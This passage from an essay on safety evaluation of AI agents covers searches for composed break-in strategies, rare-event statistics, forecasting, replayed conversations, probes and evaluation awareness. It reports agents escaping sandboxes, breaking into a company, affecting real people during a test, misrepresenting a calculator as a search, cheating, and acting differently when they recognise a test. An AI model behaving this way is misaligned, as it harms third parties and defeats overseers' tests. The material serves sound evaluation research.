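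The same search finds nothing under composition, because no episode contains the whole strategy. But a reviewer can look for the parts and check whether they connect. A program can do this without listing every possible path, of which there may be billions. It starts at the administrator account and works backward, marking every situation from which a recorded action leads to one it has already marked. With 20 shared situations and three recorded actions in each, it checks only 60 actions. If the developer knows how likely the policy is to take each action, a similar calculation gives the chance that the policy reaches the account.

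This works only if the program and the network treat the same situations as equivalent. In the credential-store example, whether the episodes joined depended on whether the log recorded an administrator's request. A network may also connect situations that are merely similar, as the box-moving agents seem to have done, so the program can miss important links.

The reviewer should also check whether training made wider access attractive, as it made the banana attractive to the pigeons. If episodes in which the agent gained wider access earned more reward than otherwise similar episodes, the agent may have learned to move toward such access, even though nobody meant to reward it.

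If the agent imitates a strategy, the strategy comes from the text that the model learned to predict. That text probably describes almost any well-known way to break into a computer, so finding a match does little to narrow down what the agent will do. If the agent invents a strategy, the logs contain neither the strategy nor its parts. Reviewers may still find that training often rewarded trying unfamiliar commands after an error, which would make invention more likely but wouldn't indicate what the agent would invent.

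### Testing combinations

Suppose the office agent has 50 skills. It can combine them into 6.25 million four-step sequences (50⁴). At a minute each, one computer would need almost 12 years to run every sequence, and five-step sequences would take 50 times as long.

Developers can narrow the search by working backward from the outcomes they fear. If only three of the skills, such as editing permissions or creating accounts, directly increase the agent's power, 375,000 four-step sequences end with one of them. Most of these can't happen, because one step doesn't leave the computer in a state where the next can begin. If only five skills can lead into any given skill, 375 sequences remain (3 × 5 × 5 × 5).

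If a reactive policy has no memory, it responds to a situation the same way however it got there, so testers can also reduce the testing needed by starting it in the middle of a sequence. Suppose a strategy has four steps and the agent takes each with a probability of 10%. The full strategy will occur about once in 10,000 episodes, so even 10,000 full tests might miss it. But 2,000 short tests, 500 for each step, would produce about 50 successes per step, and multiplying the four success rates would usually estimate the chance of the whole strategy to within a factor of two.

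The shortcut is unsafe for a planner, which might copy a password only when it already has a use for it. It also needs care with a language model, whose input includes a record of everything it has done so far in the episode, so testers would have to supply a realistic record for each starting point. They would also have to test each step in the exact situation that the previous step leaves behind, because an agent can have a high average score on a skill and still always behave differently in that situation.

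This kind of testing suits composition best, and it also covers transfer and imitation when the strategy uses skills on the list. It can't cover an invented step, which isn't on the list. Testers can partly get around this by offering the agent an opportunity and checking only the result. For example, they can check whether the agent's account is now an administrator, even if no one anticipated how it could become one.

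OpenAI built a test of this sort after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. It gave models difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond the target they had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0%. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems. In most scenarios, the agent could solve the task only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the following results.

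| Model | Scenarios in which it used credentials or files from outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

These models can reason before they act, so the figures are not rates for reactive policies. But they show that a behaviour can be common enough to measure once an agent has a reason and an opportunity for it. Tests must only simulate that opportunity, however. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network while the model had access to the real internet. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went outside the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer enables internet access by default in these tests.

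### When 10,000 tests find nothing

Suppose an agent never seizes administrator rights in 10,000 independent tests. If its true rate of seizure per test is p, the chance of seeing no seizures is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.03%. This is the upper limit on the rate at 95% confidence. The true rate could be zero, but the result is also compatible with about 300 seizures in a million uses. To lower the limit to one in a million, the developer would need about 3 million tests without a seizure.

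The tests also have to be independent. If the 10,000 tests consist of 100 tasks with the names and file paths changed, and the agent treats all versions of a task alike, they provide about as much evidence as 100 tests, and the upper limit rises to about 3%.

Above all, the tests have to resemble actual use. Suppose one real job in 1,000 leaves a password file open, and the agent takes over the computer in half of those jobs. That is about 500 takeovers in a million jobs. If the tests never include an open password file, running more of them won't reveal the problem. Realistic tests matter most for composition, because the agent may behave well on every skill separately and still misbehave when one job leads into another.

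Concentrating the tests on dangerous situations makes a clean result more informative. Suppose administrator rights are available in all 10,000 tests but in only 1% of real use. If the tests find no seizures, the upper limit for seizures in those situations is about three per million real uses. But the developer then has to estimate how common such situations are, and must either know that the agent is harmless elsewhere or test that separately.

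### Forecasting behaviour that hasn't happened yet

An agent with a 1% chance of misbehaving on a request will usually pass a single test on it, so recording only whether it misbehaved will usually miss the risk. Repeating the test or examining the probabilities the model assigns to its answers can reveal that chance. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used these probabilities in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict behavior across many more requests than they had tested.

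Their method extrapolates from the ten requests in the test that are most likely to cause misbehaviour. Let Q(n) be the probability of misbehaviour that only one request in n exceeds. For large n, they expect log(−log Q(n)) to fall in a straight line as log n rises, so they fit a line to those ten requests and extend it. As an invented example, suppose one request in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of causing the behaviour, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −6.9 and −4.6, so the logarithm shrinks in size by a third with each tenfold increase in n.

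| Number of requests | Chance for the riskiest request | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | Test |
| 1,000 | 1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 12.9% | Forecast |

In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues tried to predict whether a model would reveal how to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the probability for the riskiest of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the requests rather than focusing on the riskiest, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

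They also studied power-seeking, self-preservation and attempts by a model to copy itself elsewhere. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 instructions about its job and personality, then asked it questions with two possible answers, such as whether to carry out changes that would temporarily shut it down. Forecasts of the highest probability of a harmful answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The errors rose to 14 and 18 points in the cases where a developer would most need a forecast, when no instruction in the test had pushed that probability above 50%.

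This is some of the more relevant evidence about rare behaviour, because choosing between two answers is close to a reactive decision. But the choice takes only one step, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model may act differently outside a multiple-choice question. Their forecasts also assume that real requests come from the same mix as the test requests, so the method can predict a rare composition only if the tests include situations where its parts can combine.

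Another way to study a rare event is to make it more common and then correct for the change. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sample answers from an unsafe version of a model and weight each one by how likely the original model was to give it, compared with the unsafe version. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times more likely to give a certain harmful answer, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of one. Fifty such answers in 500 samples would then imply a rate of one in 10,000 for the original. At that rate, 500 samples from the original would contain no such answer about 95% of the time. Angell and colleagues report that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

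Developers could adapt this by training a copy of the office agent to take administrator rights and then calculating how likely the original agent is to make the same choices. This could work for a composed or imitated strategy that the copy has learned, but it would miss an invented strategy that the copy never found. Long sequences would also be harder to assess, because the weights for all the steps multiply, so a few episodes can dominate the estimate.

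*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents a method that induced severe resource consumption in ten models with public weights and two frontier models, and estimated how often ordinary prompts would cause it. Using a lot of resources is different from gaining lasting control over them, but the result suggests that researchers can estimate how often some rare behaviours occur without seeing inside a model.

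### Replaying real conversations

The methods above work only if someone names the behaviour in advance. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to relax that requirement. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed its last response and had the new model write a replacement. An automated auditor then searched the new responses for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and other programs measured the rates of known ones. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models.

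When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, the replays predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. On the types of misbehaviour where the researchers could compare the replays with tests built from difficult prompts, the replays were right 92% of the time and the tests 54%. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. But for GPT-5.4, assuming that rates hadn't changed since the last model worked about as well. The replays beat that assumption on 11 of 20 types of misbehaviour. Among the 11 types whose rates had changed substantially, they beat it on 8.

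The auditor's main success was "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have caught this before release. It was the only significant new misalignment they knew of in that period, so this success is little evidence of how many subtler problems the auditor would catch. Their worst forecast was also about calculator hacking. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would do it 1.7 times per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2. Most of that error seems to have come from differences between the replay system and the real service.

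Replays can reveal any strategy that occurs often enough in familiar conversations, even an invented one. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of 1 million. Replays also can't cover situations the earlier model never encountered. If the new office agent is the first that can edit permissions, replaying old conversations won't show what it does with that ability.

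Agents are harder to replay because their actions change files and other systems. Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate those systems' responses, and gave it a copy of the original code and records of earlier commands. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used Codex, the company's coding agent. When a separate model compared a real session with a simulated one, it misidentified which was real 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator didn't have the code and command records, the error rate was 11.6%.

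The method replaces only one response at a time, so it could miss a strategy that spans several user requests. This matters less for an agent, because a session can contain hundreds of commands. The models in the study also reasoned before responding, so the error rates might differ for reactive agents.

### Looking for a plan

If an agent reasons in writing, developers can read its reasoning. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8's written reasoning was a good reflection of what it then did, but OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. A reactive agent writes no reasoning before it acts, so developers have none to read. If they trained it to copy a slower model that does reason in writing, that model's reasoning might explain a strategy that the reactive agent will carry out.

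Developers could also use probes to look for plans inside the network, as Bush and colleagues did with a Sokoban agent. A probe can find a strategy only if the network represents it in advance. A model that learned a whole break-in by imitating text might represent the last step before it takes the first, much as some models choose a rhyme before writing the line. But if the strategy is composed of separate rules, the network may not represent the whole strategy anywhere. For example, one rule might copy passwords, another might use passwords to log in, and a third might add missing permissions. These rules produce a break-in only when each action creates the situation that triggers the next.

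Barnett raised a related problem when he discussed the switch case agent and its stored routines. He warned that a tool built on the assumption that an agent is searching for ways to achieve a well-defined objective would fail on such an agent. He thought this especially likely if the conditions that select a routine were complicated, nested and part of a larger loop.

Hubinger replied that an objective made of several pieces would not be much harder to understand. He said the switch would be simple, and most of the difficulty would be in understanding the optimisation that gave the agent its abilities. He worried more about agents whose objectives change in response to their own optimisation, because the objective and the optimisation could become hard to separate. He also said he was still unsure whether interpretability would work.

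Hubinger's reply is persuasive for the lunar lander, where anyone who could read the rules would see that the agent steers toward red ground. It is less persuasive for the office agent, because a reader could understand all three of its rules and see nothing wrong with any of them. To find the strategy, the reader would also have to work out what each action does to the computer and which rule applies next. Understanding the rules still helps a great deal, because developers can then trace sequences of actions without running the agent. But a tool that searches the network for an objective would not find those sequences.

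A network's value estimates may not predict its behaviour either, since the CoinRun agent ran straight past the place with the highest estimated value. A high estimated value for having administrator rights would be a good reason to run more tests, but it would not show that the agent will seek them.

Probes for plans are useful even when they find none, because testing each step of a strategy separately is safe only if the agent doesn't plan. If a careful search finds no plans, that is some evidence that the agent doesn't plan, though a probe can miss a plan that the network stores in an unexpected form.

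### Behaving well only in tests

A reactive agent can't reason that it should behave well only during tests, which is one reason to prefer it. A planner that wanted wider access could predict that taking it during a test would delay its release, and so wait until after release. A reactive agent that leaves the administrator list alone in a test has not made that prediction.

A reactive policy can still behave differently in tests out of habit. Suppose training penalised the agent for taking access rights on practice computers, all of which had names beginning with "test". The agent might learn to be careful only on computers with such names. A decision tree could do this without any understanding of tests. Some of the models in *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* learned a similar habit from their rewards.

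Such cues are easy to find. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether records of its own behaviour came from tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of records from ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Its reasoning suggested it relied mostly on obvious features, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file called "solution.py". It had much more difficulty telling replayed conversations from real ones.

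Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple probes of the models' internal activity could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models examined, with scores above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models also often mistake real use for a test. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models with instructions describing real use still gave a probability of 15% to 55% that they were in a test.

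Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reports that Sheshadri and colleagues found a difference in compliance above 1% in only five of 25 models, and that Knecht and colleagues found that openly mentioning a test had limited effect on behaviour. Changing one cue while keeping everything else the same is a direct way to check. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the blogger peralice added a line to a task saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1's rate of cheating hardly changed, from 57% to 53%, but Claude Fable 5.2's fell from 34% to 7%. Peralice calls the result very tentative, and the comparison covers only one environment. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a flawed coding task that was not designed as a trap.

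This kind of comparison should work especially well on reactive agents. If a reactive agent's habit is triggered by a computer's name, changing the name should stop it, whereas a planner that no longer sees one sign of a test may look for others. It is hard to guess which cue to change, because a network can pick up on features that people don't notice.

The most useful tests may also be the easiest for a model to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes between a model suspecting a test because of its environment and suspecting one because of its task. Developers can make the environment more realistic, but some dangerous opportunities are so unlike a model's usual work that it can recognise the test from the task alone. The office agent is easier to test in this respect because editing permissions is part of its job, so a test can look just like an ordinary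 request.

### What developers say about their evidence

When developers release a new model, they publish a system card, which reports on the model's tests and risks. In several cards from 2026, developers acknowledge that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, weakens their evidence. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra lists it as a limitation of its alignment tests. Anthropic described the rates of evaluation awareness in Mythos 5 as significant and said the model did not always mention its suspicions. Anthropic also reported that Sonnet 5 mentioned such suspicions significantly more often than earlier models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out that developers can't treat silence as reassurance, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

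Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, were more likely than any other recent Claude model to say they suspected a test. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic said this made their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. Anthropic also uses tools that examine a model's internals to judge whether awareness of a test affected a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports such suspicion in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The post objects that the system card includes almost nothing about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. This gap is serious because a 3.1% rate of sandbox escapes is much less reassuring if the model would escape more often when it did not suspect a test.

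System cards also give an overall judgement of risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, kept the estimate at "low".

A list of test results is weaker than an argument that connects them to a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The context matters because it affects which actions an agent can combine. Suppose a developer shows that an office agent is safe partly because it can find passwords and log in but can't edit permissions. If a customer later gives it a tool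 for editing permissions, the agent may be able to complete a sequence that was impossible during testing. The safety case then no longer applies, even though nobody has retrained the agent.
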